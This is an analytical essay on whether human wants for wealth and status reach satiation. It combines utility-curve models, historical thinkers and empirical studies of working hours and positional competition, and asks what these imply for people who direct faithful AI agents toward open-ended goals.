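# Whether Human Ambition Levels Off: Wealth, Status Competition and the People Who Direct AI Agents

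## What it means for ambition to level off

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal on a person's behalf with little supervision. The person who sets the goal is the agent's principal. One principal might ask an agent to book a week in Lisbon for under $2,000, while another might ask for help in making a company the largest in its market. The first goal is met once the bookings are made, and a thousand more agents would hardly improve the holiday. The second has no such end point, because rivals respond, the market grows, and even the leading firm can benefit from a longer lead. A goal is open-ended if nobody ever fully achieves it and more resources would always help.

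Philosophers and economists have argued for more than two thousand years about whether human wants are unlimited or whether most people would at some point have enough. The argument bears on AI because some people expect agents to be safe since each receives a limited task. That leaves open what the people directing the agents will go on asking for.

### Why limited tasks settle little

The worry about open-ended goals rests on an argument called instrumental convergence. In its standard form, from the philosopher Bostrom (2012), the argument is that some things help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them, whatever they ultimately want. These include staying in existence, resources, information and open options. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, suggests that many or all of them are forms of power. For example, more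 laboratories, money and influence over regulators would help both someone who wants to cure cancer and someone who wants to corner the market in cancer drugs. An open-ended goal always gives an agent reason to gather more, whereas a finite task does so only until it is done, apart from the little extra certainty that spare resources provide.

People don't always pursue what would be useful to them, though. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money would serve many of his own goals, but he still would not rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He says most people seek some money, far fewer seek great power at others' expense, and hardly anyone seeks world domination, partly because most people find the prospect unappealing. He is arguing against the claim that AI systems will seek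 catastrophic amounts of power, but this part of his argument is about people and can be checked against evidence. Tarsney defends part of the convergence argument but concedes that it often predicts little, because without knowing an agent's final goal, one cannot always tell which of its options gives it more power. The prediction is firmer for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power. If that is also true of people, modest ambition in those with few options is weak evidence about those with many.

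Suppose that agents seek nothing for themselves. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) recommends something close to this: agents should work within a mandate their user has approved, leave project priorities to the user, and refer back any commitment beyond the mandate. An owner who wants the largest company in the market can easily accept these limits. She asks for a survey of her rivals, then a draft bid for one of them, then a cheaper supplier, then a letter to the legislators considering a new licensing rule, and she can keep adding tasks as each one ends. The limits still help, because she can decline any commitment that needs her approval and other people can hold her to what she approved, but they restrain the agent and not her ambition.

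In economists' agency theory, as *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) summarises it, delegating saves the principal's attention but carries risks when the agent's objectives diverge from the principal's and its behaviour is hard to monitor. A perfectly faithful agent would remove those risks, but it may also make ambition less likely to level off. Ambitious people have always had to recruit, pay and persuade others, who tire, object or leave, and faithful agents remove much of that difficulty. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) anticipates economies in which agents act for different users, groups and organisations, so one principal's agents will regularly encounter another's.

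### Slowing, a ceiling and a stop

"People eventually have enough" can mean at least three things, and much of the dispute comes from switching between them. Economists call the value of something to its owner its utility. Diminishing marginal utility means that each further unit adds less value than the last. Bounded utility means that value approaches a ceiling as resources grow, whether or not it ever stops rising. Satiation is the point beyond which more adds no value. Three invented people, each with a different relation to wealth, show how much these ideas differ.

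| Value to the owner of holding | $1m | $2m | $4m | $8m | $16m | $1,024m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slows, with no ceiling | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 110 |
| Has a ceiling of 100, never stops rising | 50 | 75 | 87.5 | 93.8 | 96.9 | 99.95 |
| Stops at $8m | 40 | 70 | 90 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

All three rows show diminishing marginal utility, but only the person in the bottom row ever reaches satiation. Satiation implies a ceiling on utility, and a ceiling implies that gains eventually shrink, but neither implication holds in reverse. Evidence that the tenth million matters less to someone than the first is therefore consistent with all three rows and doesn't show which one describes that person. By the definition above, the person in the middle row still has an open-ended goal, since more always helps a little. Yet she would risk or sacrifice almost nothing for the next million, so in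 practice she may be hard to tell from someone who has stopped.

A person can stop pursuing more while still wanting it, because the pursuit takes time and effort. In *Imagine There's No Scarcity*, Roberts describes himself as a wealthy man who no longer gives priority to acquiring more. He then doubts this account, because he dreams of being back at the office and thinks he has only suppressed his will to strive. This is one man's introspection, but it shows why neither conduct nor self-report is enough on its own to establish whether someone has stopped wanting more.

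The table also assumes that wealth matters to its owner regardless of what anyone else has. That assumption fails for positional goods, whose value to their owner depends on how much of them others have. Thorstein Veblen and Fred Hirsch built accounts of whole economies around such goods. Rank is the clearest example, and it is zero-sum because one party can rise only if others fall. Only one firm can be the largest, for instance. Status, the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that a person receives from others, overlaps with rank but may be less strictly zero-sum, because a town can come to respect more of its people without thinking less of the rest. Positional wants can keep ambition from leveling off even in the table's bottom row. An owner who would be content with twice her nearest rival's sales has a satiation point, but it rises whenever the rival grows.

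### Aristotle, Hobbes and Keynes

Aristotle argued in *Politics*, written around 350 BC, that wealth has a limit, disagreeing with the poet Solon's line that no bound to riches has been fixed for man. He reasoned that wealth is a set of instruments, and "the end is always the limit" of the means. A household needs only so much grain and so many tools to live well, and more grain beyond that is of no use. Once coinage let people trade for money, a second kind of acquisition arose whose end is money itself, and an end has no built-in limit. Both kinds use the same property, so people confuse them and come to think a household exists to enlarge its hoard. Aristotle blamed the confusion on people who are intent on living rather than on living well, and who want unlimited means because their desires have no limit.

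Aristotle acknowledged that people do not keep to his limit on wealth; all getters of wealth, he wrote, increase their hoard without limit. His argument also applies only to goals that a definite quantity of means can serve. A good household life may be such a goal, but being the largest company in the market is not, and curing every disease may not be either. Aristotle also imagined tools that could do their own work, such as a shuttle that wove by itself, and concluded that masters would then need no slaves, but he did not ask whether the masters would want more cloth.

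Thomas Hobbes denied that desire ever comes to rest. In *Of the Difference of Manners*, the eleventh chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), he described happiness as a continual progress of desire from one object to the next, and attributed to people in general a "restless desire of power after power" that ends only when they die. He thought people sometimes seek more because they hope for greater delight or are not content with moderate power, but also because they cannot secure what they already have without acquiring more. On this account, a person with finite wants can still seek unlimited means of securing them. The remedy would also differ from Aristotle's, because thinking clearly about ends does not help someone who fears a rival, whereas a trustworthy guarantee of safety might help a good deal. Even so, Hobbes thought that kings who had made themselves safe went on to new desires, some for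 fame through conquest, others for ease or admiration.

The modern form of the dispute comes from the economist John Maynard Keynes, who divided needs into two classes in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). People feel absolute needs whatever the situation of their fellows, and Keynes thought these might soon be satisfied, so that people would turn their energies to other things. People feel relative needs only if meeting those needs lifts them above others. Keynes allowed that these might be insatiable, for "the higher the general level, the higher still are they".

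Keynes based his forecast on absolute needs and largely set aside relative ones. Instead, he predicted a change in morals, in which people would stop admiring the accumulation of wealth once it no longer served society. He still expected many people of "intense, unsatisfied purposiveness" to go on pursuing wealth blindly, and he compared them to a tailor in Lewis Carroll's *Sylvie and Bruno*. A professor owes the tailor two thousand pounds and offers to pay four thousand if he will wait another year. The tailor agrees, as he has every year, and will keep waiting until he dies.

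### The fifteen-hour week

Keynes's view is unusually easy to check because he gave numbers. He predicted that living standards in the advanced countries would be four to eight times higher within a century, and he thought three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week would be enough work to keep people contented. It is debatable whether he meant this as a firm date. Bibow (2024), in *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren*, which borrows Keynes's title, reads him as describing a gradual process, not promising a general fifteen-hour week by 2030.

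Keynes's income forecast came true, and Bibow estimates that the gain since 1930 has exceeded Keynes's range, but working hours did not fall as he expected. In *Keynes's Mistake*, a chapter of their book *How Much Is Enough?*, Robert and Edward Skidelsky put the working week in industrial countries at roughly fifty hours in 1930 and forty about eighty years later. They explain that Keynes relied on diminishing marginal utility, expecting people to cut their hours as income rose until an extra hour's pay was worth no more to them than an extra hour of leisure. They think he went wrong by treating needs and wants as the same thing, when needs are finite and wants can expand indefinitely.

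Keynes's prediction of a fifteen-hour week looks better over a longer period. *Global Labour Hours in Paid and Unpaid Work* (Andreescu, Loubes and colleagues, 2025) finds that annual hours per worker worldwide fell from about 3,200 in 1800 to about 2,100 in 2025, while output per hour rose about 24-fold. It estimates that a 1% rise in productivity goes with a 0.15% fall in hours. So people did take some of their gains as leisure, but at that rate an eightfold rise in productivity would shorten a fifty-hour week only to about 37 hours, and reaching fifteen hours would take a roughly three-thousandfold rise. This calculation is only a benchmark, because the paper calls the relation between productivity and hours political and credits unions and labour parties with much of the decline.

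Gethin and Saez (2026), in *How Much Does the World Work?*, go further and call Keynes's expectation "entirely wrong". They used surveys from 160 countries and counted hours per adult, including adults without jobs. Among people aged 20 to 59, they found no general fall in hours as countries grow richer. Americans of that age work about 30 hours a week on average, roughly the same as in 1900, because women's paid work rose as men's fell. Hours fell among the young and the old, which Gethin and Saez attribute to schools and pensions. They disagree with Andreescu and colleagues partly over whom to count and from what date. The disagreement also narrows when hours are counted over a whole lifetime. Crafts (2022), in *The 15‐Hour Week*, calculated that the hours of leisure and home production a person in Britain could expect over a lifetime rose by 58% between 1931 and 2011, mostly through longer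 retirement.

None of this shows that wants are insatiable, because laws, pensions and employers also shape working hours, and many people in rich countries still have pressing needs. But people who slow down don't necessarily stop. Incomes passed the level that Keynes thought would be enough, and most people of working age kept working. In Keynes's day the rich worked shorter hours than the poor. The Skidelskys report that working hours among the wealthy have since risen, especially in the United States and Britain, and they link the change to competition for status.

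### By head and by resources

Working hours are only one kind of evidence, and an imprecise one. In surveys, people report how much they want and how satisfied they are with what they have. Experiments test whether people will give up money for rank or for control over others. The later lives of people who became rich show which of them stop striving for more, and the use of AI systems as they get cheaper shows whether people run out of things to delegate. There is also a public record of what the people who run AI companies say they want and what they do.

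The share of principals with open-ended goals can depend on how one counts. Suppose that, out of a hundred principals, ninety-nine want trips booked and forms filled in, while one wants the largest company in the market and controls half of the group's computing power. Open-ended goals then belong to 1% of principals by headcount, but to 50% in a resource-weighted count, which weights people by the wealth or computing power they control.

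## What diminishing marginal utility implies about when people stop

Keynes's reasoning about working hours relied on the rule that people stop once a further gain is worth no more to them than the effort it takes. The same rule applies to the pursuit of wealth. When people stop depends on how quickly marginal utility falls and how much effort the next gain takes, and AI agents may greatly reduce that effort.

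### Four curves

In the formulas below, w is a person's wealth in millions of dollars and u is the utility of that wealth. Marginal utility is the slope of u plotted against w, or roughly how much utility another million dollars adds.

| Curve | Utility u | Marginal utility | Marginal utility at w = 1, 2, 4 | Ceiling | Satiation point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | ln w | 1/w | 1, 0.5, 0.25 | None | None |
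| Reciprocal | −1/w | 1/w² | 1, 0.25, 0.06 | 0, never reached | None |
| Exponential | 1 − e^(−w) | e^(−w) | 0.37, 0.14, 0.02 | 1, never reached | None |
| Quadratic, with b = 5 | bw − w²/2 | b − w | 4, 3, 1 | 12.5, reached at b | w = b |

Marginal utility falls in every row. On the logarithmic curve, each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility, so utility grows without limit. On the reciprocal curve, each doubling closes half of the remaining distance to the ceiling. Its values are negative, but only differences in utility matter. On the exponential curve, each extra million closes about 63% of the remaining distance to its ceiling. Only the quadratic curve has a peak, at b, beyond which a person would prefer less wealth.

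Economists call such a peak a bliss point. Barnett points out in *The Effects of Bliss on Welfare Economics* that bliss points are consistent with selfish preferences, perfect knowledge and perfect rationality.

### Where effort stops paying

As an illustration, suppose someone starts with very little, and each unit of effort earns her a fixed sum h but lowers her utility by k. She should continue as long as h times her marginal utility exceeds k. With logarithmic utility, she stops when h/w = k, or w = h/k. The same step gives the other three rules. The table sets h at $1m and k at 0.25, then reduces k a hundredfold to represent an AI agent doing almost all of the work.

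| Curve | Stops at | Before the agent | With the agent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | h/k | $4m | $400m | 100-fold |
| Reciprocal | √(h/k) | $2m | $20m | 10-fold |
| Exponential | ln(h/k) | $1.4m | $6.0m | $4.6m more |
| Quadratic, with b = 5 | b − k/h | $4.75m | $4.9975m | Never past $5m |

The units of utility are arbitrary, so the dollar figures in different rows are not comparable, and only the change along each row matters. All four rules depend only on the ratio of h to k, so an agent that brings in a hundred times as much for the same effort would move the stopping points just as far.

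In the logarithmic case, the person's total effort is w/h, or 1/k units, and each unit imposes a burden of k, so her total burden is always 1. If each unit becomes a hundred times less burdensome, she makes a hundred times as much effort (or has her agent make it) and becomes a hundred times richer, but her total burden stays the same. The person with the reciprocal curve takes part of the benefit as a lighter total burden, which falls to a tenth of what it was.

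Something similar happens with wages, if w now stands for yearly income and effort for hours of work. When hourly pay rises eightfold, someone with a logarithmic curve works the same hours, while someone with a reciprocal curve goes from fifty hours a week to about eighteen, close to what Keynes predicted. With a bliss point, hours eventually fall almost in proportion to the rise in pay. *Answer for Question from My Last Ph.D. Micro Midterm* describes a whole economy in which workers cut their hours as consumption nears satiation, to avoid reaching it, and output slowly approaches the satiation level while employment falls.

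### When gains grow with wealth

A fixed sum per unit of effort describes wages fairly well, but ownership less well. An owner may spend an afternoon on a decision that raises her firm's value by 1%, whether the firm is worth $10m or $10bn. The decision brings her $100,000 in the first case and $100m in the second.

Suppose each unit of effort adds a fraction r to the wealth a person already has. In the logarithmic case, the gain in utility is rw × 1/w = r, because the falling value of each dollar exactly offsets the growing number of dollars. If r is greater than k, she never has a reason to stop, however rich she becomes. With the reciprocal curve she stops at r/k, so an agent that cuts k a hundredfold now raises her stopping point a hundredfold instead of tenfold. With the exponential curve she also stops eventually, and with the quadratic she still never passes b.

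The richest people can therefore have as much reason to continue as anyone else, even with diminishing marginal utility. But the cancellation depends on r staying constant. Markets are limited in size, so opportunities to earn another 1% may get scarcer as a fortune grows, and then even someone with a logarithmic utility curve would eventually stop.

### What estimates of curvature imply

Most economists who estimate how quickly marginal utility falls assume that it equals 1/w^ρ, where w is wealth or income and ρ measures curvature. A 1% rise in w lowers marginal utility by about ρ%. Setting ρ to 1 gives the logarithmic curve above, and setting it to 2 gives the reciprocal one. Utility has a ceiling only if ρ is greater than 1. But 1/w^ρ never reaches zero, whatever ρ is, so economists who fit this formula to data can't find a satiation point even if there is one.

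*The Marginal Utility of Income* (Layard, Mayraz and Nickell, 2007) estimated ρ from six surveys that covered more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005. It compared household income with happiness or life satisfaction, rescaled to run from 0 to 10, among people aged 30 to 55, controlling for age, sex, education, marital status and employment. The combined estimate was 1.26, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.16 to 1.37, and every survey gave an estimate between 1.19 and 1.34. One possible bias is that people already at the top of the scale can't report being any happier, which would make happiness seem to level off with income faster than it does. The paper found some sign of this, but correcting for it lowered the estimate only to 1.24.

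Later estimates are similar or a little higher. Acland (2025), in *Distributional weighting in benefit–cost analysis is practical and effective*, cites a meta-analysis suggesting a range of 1.2 to 2.0 and uses the midpoint, 1.6. At that value, a dollar is worth about two and a half times as much to an American household on $40,000 a year as to one on the median income, and about half as much to one on $138,000.

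These numbers can go straight into the stopping rules. With fixed gains a person stops at (h/k)^(1/ρ), and with proportional gains at (r/k)^(1/(ρ−1)).

| ρ | What a dollar is worth after wealth doubles | Rise in stopping point when effort gets 100 times cheaper, fixed gains | The same, proportional gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100-fold | Never stops |
| 1.26 | 42% | 39-fold | 49 million-fold |
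| 1.6 | 33% | 18-fold | 2,200-fold |
| 2 | 25% | 10-fold | 100-fold |

The figure of 49 million is not a literal estimate, but it shows that with a ρ of 1.26 and proportional gains, nobody is likely to reach a stopping point. Strictly speaking, utility is bounded at that curvature, but a person needs about fourteen times as much wealth to halve her remaining distance to the upper bound, and fourteen times as much again to halve it again. Across the range of estimates, whether gains are fixed or proportional matters more than the exact value of ρ.

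The evidence is weakest for the very rich, who matter most to this question. Layard and colleagues left out the top and bottom 5% of incomes, where they could see no clear relationship with happiness. Acland says economists know much about marginal utility only for incomes of roughly $14,000 to $140,000 a year, after tax and adjusted for household size. That range includes about 85% of American households but excludes billionaires. If we extend the formula beyond it, a dollar is worth about 1/4,000 as much to someone with a thousand times the income when ρ is 1.2, and a millionth as much when ρ is 2.

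The same survey answers can also imply a satiation point or none, depending on the formula fitted to them. Layard and colleagues also fitted a more flexible curve, which adds the square of log income. It peaks at about seven times average income in the European Social Survey and about 150 times in the American General Social Survey. Those peaks are at or beyond the edge of the incomes in the data, so they aren't evidence that people have enough at that level. The estimates also compare people within the same country and year, so they can't separate the benefit of having more from the benefit of having more than one's neighbours.

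A single ρ may also be the wrong thing to look for. In *Diminishing Marginal Utility Revisited*, Kimball, Reck and colleagues (2024) put hypothetical choices to 278 Americans by telephone in 2005. One question asked whether $1,000 for a family on the respondent's own income would make a bigger difference than $4,000 for a similar family with twice the income. Anyone who thought the two equal would have a ρ of 2. Other questions dealt with risky jobs, putting off a purchase for a year, and gifts to grown-up children. The median ρ ran from 0.6 for shifting purchases between years to 13.2 for gifts, and people varied widely around those medians. The survey was small, the questions were hard, and only 97 people answered the ones about gifts. But a ρ of 0.6 is below 1, which means utility has no ceiling, and willingness to wait for more is arguably more relevant than generosity to who keeps accumulating.

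Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, objects to all of these methods. Choices show which of two outcomes a person prefers but not by how much, so stretching or compressing the utility scale doesn't change the choices it predicts. Someone who turns down a gamble on her savings may dislike risk itself rather than value a second million less than the first. Happiness scores avoid this problem only if each step on the scale represents the same change in happiness and everyone uses the scale in the same way.

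This objection matters less than one might expect for the question of when people stop. Suppose each combination of wealth and effort has a score U for the person with the logarithmic curve, equal to her utility from wealth minus the disutility of effort. Replacing every U with 1 − e^(−U) gives the scores a ceiling of 1 but leaves their order unchanged, so she still stops at h/k. As long as no risk is involved, whether her utility has a ceiling therefore makes no difference to how long she keeps going. That depends on how much effort she will trade for how much wealth, which can be observed in her choices. A satiation point can be observed too, because relabelling the scores can't make a person who is content with $5m prefer $6m.

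Working hours give a rough measure of that trade. Andreescu and colleagues found that hours fall 0.15% for each 1% rise in productivity. If each hour of work reduces utility by the same amount, this implies a ρ of about 1.18, and somewhat more if later hours in the week are more tiring. This is very close to the figure from happiness surveys. Some of the agreement must be luck, since laws and unions also affect hours, but both methods suggest that ordinary workers are nearer to the logarithmic curve than to the reciprocal one, and neither shows any sign of a bliss point.

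### New goods and a rising ceiling

The discussion so far has treated wealth as a single quantity, as if the things it could buy never changed. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay by the economist Philip Trammell, argues that changes in what wealth can buy matter most. The essay is mainly about whether human workers will keep their share of income once machines can do everything, which depends partly on whether people run out of uses for what machines make.

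Trammell thinks people would nearly stop wanting more if they had only a fixed set of ordinary goods. Someone with warehouses full of cars, clothes and food, and robots that cook better than any chef, would rather have one concert ticket than another doubling of everything else. Economists in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have made the same argument about horses, cheese and yurts. They would have been right about those goods, but people later invented cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace. Each set of goods can satisfy people only up to a limit, and new goods keep raising that limit. Trammell made two qualifications in an earlier talk, *New Products and Long Term Welfare*. He compared middle-class people in each society, so the pleasure of owning more horses than anyone else plays no part. And a product has to do something new to raise the limit. A loaf of bread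 twice the usual size doesn't, since people could already buy two loaves.

The argument is convincing as an account of living standards, but its implications for how much wealth people will want are less clear. Forethought offers two formulas for the value of money, u = N(1 − e^(−w/N)) and u = N(1 − e^(−w)), where N rises as new goods appear, and treats them as rough alternatives. Both have a ceiling of N, but they imply very different stopping points. Under the first, a person stops at N × ln(h/k), so a tenfold rise in N means she stops at ten times as much wealth. Under the second, she stops at ln(Nh/k), and the same rise adds only $2.3m to her stopping point, however rich she already is. With the earlier values of h and k, her stopping point would rise from $1.4m to $13.9m under the first formula and to $3.7m under the second.

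The difference is whether new goods give people more things to spend money on or better things for the same money. The smartphone seems to be the second kind. If a middle-class American today is better off than a Mongol with any number of horses, the reason is invention, not great wealth. Many new goods are free to use. *GDP-B* (Collis, Diewert and colleagues, 2025) used choice experiments to value goods such as Facebook and smartphone cameras, whose benefits standard economic statistics capture poorly. Such goods can improve people's lives a lot without giving anyone a reason to become richer.

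Other goods start out expensive. *Transforming Luxury to Necessity* describes a common pattern in which firms first aim a new product at affluent buyers, and it becomes an everyday necessity as costs fall. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, builds a similar model. The value of each good has a limit, productivity in making it rises until it is free, and buyers move their spending to newer goods that are still scarce. He compares this to books, where anyone can open as many copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like and people spend their money on new titles. In such a world there is always something left to buy. But much of what extra wealth buys is earlier access to things, most of which a patient person can have later for little or nothing.

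Time is a tighter limit. Forethought notes that the main drawback of consuming something is often the time it takes away from something else, and Trammell would pay not to watch most films, including many he would mildly enjoy. Billionaires have no more hours in a day than anyone else. If new goods mostly compete for those hours, they replace old ones without raising total spending, which again favours the second formula. The essay replies that people could also spend money on loosening such limits, for instance on treatments that let them sleep less or live longer, and on research into goods that don't yet exist. Such spending has no obvious upper limit, though it differs from buying things to enjoy.

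Soft drinks are a small example of variety seeming to hold off satiation. The essay reports that the supply of soda per American grew many times over during the last century, while the original Coca-Cola's share of sales fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20%. Much of the growth came from new varieties. But people don't need to be rich to try every soda in a shop.

New goods therefore make it unlikely that a whole society will permanently run out of things to want. They are much weaker evidence that one person, choosing among the goods available now, wants a second billion dollars for what it can buy. Trammell finds it very plausible that people in rich countries are already close to the ceiling for today's goods. He adds that the prospect of better goods is a reason to save more, so someone whose spending has leveled off may keep accumulating wealth.

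### Sharing a thousandfold gain

People may stop fighting over resources even if they never stop wanting more. In his 2018 talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler asked what would happen to conflict if humanity suddenly had a thousand times as many resources. A later essay with the same title describes two parties dividing resources. If the total is fixed, one party can gain only at the other's expense. If it grows a thousandfold, both can become vastly richer, and under logarithmic utility the difference between getting 50% and getting 90% is small compared with the gain from either share. Trying to take 90% also risks a fight that could destroy the gain.

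An example shows how much depends on the shape of the utility curve. Suppose two parties each start with half of the total. After the expansion, one of them can accept an equal split or try to take 90%. If the attempt fails, it keeps only what it started with. The table gives the highest risk of failure at which the attempt would still be worth making.

| Value of resources | Total grows by half | Total grows 1,000-fold |
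|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the amount | 71% | 44% |
| Logarithmic | 59% | 8% |
| Reciprocal | 47% | 0.04% |

If utility is logarithmic, a party that would otherwise gamble at worse than even odds would refuse a one-in-ten risk once it has the prospect of a thousandfold gain. If utility follows a reciprocal curve, which has a ceiling, the party would refuse almost any risk. Drexler's argument is therefore stronger for people whose utility has a ceiling than for the logarithmic case he uses.

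This depends heavily on how much the loser keeps, however. If the loser still gets 10% of the enlarged total, someone with logarithmic utility would accept a 27% risk of losing, whether the total grows a thousandfold or not at all. The amount of growth makes no difference for the other two curves either. So abundance discourages a grab only when fighting endangers the growth itself. A war that wrecked the technology would do that, but a lawsuit or a takeover battle probably would not.

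A related difficulty, acknowledged in the essay's footnotes, is that under plain logarithmic utility, going from $100m to $200m is worth exactly as much as going from $100,000 to $200,000. The essay replies that most people would care far more about doubling what they have now than about doubling a windfall that had already changed their lives, and it asks readers to judge the outcomes from today's position, as a single decision. That is reasonable for a treaty signed before the expansion. Once both sides are a thousand times richer, though, they would be deciding from that new position, and taking the other's share would be as tempting as it ever was, so an agreement would have to bind them in advance.

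Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* considers it reasonably likely that some people will value resources in direct proportion to the amount, with no diminishing returns, as in the top row of the table. Such a party would still accept a 44% chance of losing everything it stood to gain.

The more basic objection is that all of these calculations assume people care about the absolute amount they have. Suppose instead that a party's utility is the logarithm of its holdings divided by its rival's. An equal split then gives it zero and a 90–10 split gives it about 2.2, whatever the total. If the two sides start equal and a failed attempt to gain a larger share leaves them equal, the party has lost nothing it cares about, so it has no reason to hold back. Drexler suggests that abundance could soften rivalry over standing to some degree, since everyone could live well despite large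 gaps in wealth, but concedes that the desire for power over other people would remain a problem.

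## How competition for relative position affects demand

A party that cares only about its wealth relative to a rival's gains nothing when both become a thousand times richer. Few people feel that way about everything they own. But if much of what people want depends on how they compare with others, incomes can rise for generations without bringing anyone much closer to having enough.

### Veblen, Hirsch and Frank

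In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), the American economist Thorstein Veblen argued that people accumulate wealth mainly to outrank one another. In his speculative history, the first property was booty, which raiders kept as proof of their prowess. As industry replaced raiding, accumulated wealth became the usual proof of success, and people came to admire it for its own sake. Veblen thought that most people can't keep their self-respect for long without their neighbours' respect, so they need to own about as much as the people they consider their peers.

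The target described so far moves, but at any moment it is limited. Veblen argued that the desire for wealth has no such limit, because people soon get used to each new level of wealth and, once they reach the normal standard of their class, strain to get ever further above it. He concluded that this desire "can scarcely be satiated in any individual instance", and that satisfying it for everyone was out of the question.

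The claim about everyone is much stronger than the claim about individuals, because no amount of growth can let everybody outrank everybody else. Whether one person can get far enough ahead to be content is a psychological question, and Veblen offered no measurements to settle it. He also accepted that people accumulate wealth for comfort, security, power and the satisfaction of achieving something, although he thought emulation was stronger than these motives and largely shaped them.

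Fred Hirsch shifted attention from people's motives to what an economy can supply. His *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) coined the term "positional goods". He contrasted a material economy, in which productivity can raise output indefinitely, with a positional one, in which goods are scarce for physical or social reasons or get worse as more people use them. In the chapter *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, he argued that growth cannot satisfy desires for distinction, exclusive access and leadership. The Harvard Crimson's review of the book, *Progress on Tiptoe* (1977), compares this to a crowded circus, where a man who stands on tiptoe gets a better view only until everyone else does the same. Hirsch also predicted, as Veblen had not, that families would spend a rising share of their income on positional goods as they grew richer. Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch’s Social Limits to Growth*,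 accepts that growth will never give everyone a holiday home in the Hamptons or a child at Harvard, but finds Hirsch's conclusions needlessly gloomy.

The economist Robert Frank argued in *The Demand for Unobservable and Other Nonpositional Goods* (1985) that comparison with others affects some kinds of spending more than others, because people know what cars their acquaintances drive but not what insurance they buy. He restated the argument in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (2005) with two thought experiments. He reports that most people would rather have a 3,000-square-foot house where others have 2,000 than a 4,000-square-foot house where others have 6,000, but that most would rather have four weeks' holiday where others have six than two weeks where others have one.

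Frank argues that people buy too much housing and take too little leisure, much as rival nations buy too many arms, because they care more about relative housing than relative leisure. If they cared equally about both, the wish to get ahead in one would cancel the fear of falling behind in the other, and the race would not occur.

Competition for relative position may help explain why Keynes was wrong about working hours. People who compete over houses but not over holidays will spend much of what they gain from higher productivity on bigger houses instead of taking longer holidays. Frank cites research linking longer hours to less equal earnings, and a study by Neumark and Postlewaite in which women whose husbands earned less than their sisters' husbands were 16 to 25 percent more likely than other women to seek paid work.

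Frank thinks spending also cascades down the income scale, as the larger houses of top earners raise the standard for people just below them, whose houses then do the same for the next group down. The median new American house grew from under 1,600 square feet in 1980 to over 2,100 in 2001, more than twice the increase that he says traditional theories predict. Easier credit could explain part of that growth. Cascades also don't always reach the poorest households. In an essay in the University of Ferrara's *Note Biografiche*, Hirsch's son Donald reports that between 1968 and 1995 the richest fifth of British families more than doubled their real spending on children's toys, while the poorest fifth hardly increased theirs. Poorer parents may well have wanted to keep up but lacked the money.

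### Positional, scarce and zero-sum

Hirsch's definition of positional goods covers both beaches and the office of prime minister, which has caused some confusion. In *The Institutional Microeconomics of Positional Goods*, Vatiero distinguishes physical scarcity, as with land in a national park, from social scarcity, as with political leadership. A good can also be positional, scarce or zero-sum without being either of the others.

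| | Positional | Scarce | Zero-sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rare mineral used in factories | No | Yes | No |
| An education | Yes | No | No |
| A bet for a case of beer | No | No | Yes |
| The tallest tower in town | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The mineral is just as useful to a factory no matter how much of it other factories own. Its quantity is fixed, but a sale can still benefit both sides if the buyer has a better use for it. An education helps more in the job market when fewer rivals have one, but a country can expand education by training more teachers, and Donald Hirsch argues in the same University of Ferrara essay that wider education can make everyone more prosperous. The loser of the bet gives up exactly as much beer as the winner gains, but beer is plentiful and tastes the same no matter how much the neighbours have.

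Vatiero gives the example of the medieval Tuscan town of San Gimignano, where families built about eighty towers to show off their power and wealth, not to live in. Neighbouring towers stood a brick's width apart, although sharing walls would have been cheaper. Vatiero argues that the gap kept costs high, which excluded families who couldn't afford a whole tower.

When families in San Gimignano competed to build the tallest tower, only their ranking was zero-sum. They all had to pay for stone, so the competition as a whole may have left them worse off. A ranking can be strictly zero-sum even if nobody cares much about their place in it, and a family that didn't care about towers lost little when a neighbour built a higher one.

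### A contest between two people

Someone who wants only to be first has to keep her place after she reaches it, and that costs more whenever her rivals spend more. In some cases, her ambition is therefore open-ended, even though nobody can rank higher than first.

Two people each have wealth w, in millions of dollars, and compete in a contest where winning is worth v = 1 in utility. The first spends x, the second spends y, and the first wins with probability x/(x + y). The money she keeps gives her utility u(w − x). She increases x until another dollar would add the same expected utility whether she spent it on the contest or kept it. When both spend the same amount, this happens where u′(w − x) = 1/(4x).

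With logarithmic utility, the condition becomes w − x = 4x, so each spends 20% of her wealth, however rich they both are. With the reciprocal curve, −1/w, the share rises from about 17% at $1m to about 82% at $100m. The table adds other curves, again labelled by their curvature ρ. Only the change along each row matters.

| Share of wealth spent on the contest | $1m | $10m | $100m | $1,000m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
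| ρ = 0.5 | 22% | 8% | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| Logarithmic, ρ = 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| ρ = 1.26 | 19% | 29% | 42% | 55% |
| Reciprocal, ρ = 2 | 17% | 54% | 82% | 94% |
| Quadratic, satiated at $5m | 6% | 50% | 95% | 99.5% |

The faster people get their fill of ordinary consumption, the more they spend on the contest. The person in the bottom row would be content with $5m if she had no rival, but with one she spends almost everything above that on trying to win. She and her rival each still win half the time, as they would if each had spent one dollar.

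So far their wealth has been fixed. Suppose instead that they choose how much to earn, and that each unit of effort earns h and lowers utility by k. Each then earns what she would have earned without a rival, plus h/(4k) because of the contest, whatever the shape of her utility curve. The next table uses the same values of h and k as before, and an AI agent again divides k by 100.

| Wealth sought | No rival, before the agent | No rival, with the agent | Equal rival, before the agents | Equal rival, with the agents |
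|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | $4m | $400m | $5m | $500m |
| Reciprocal | $2m | $20m | $3m | $120m |
| Exponential | $1.4m | $6.0m | $2.4m | $106m |
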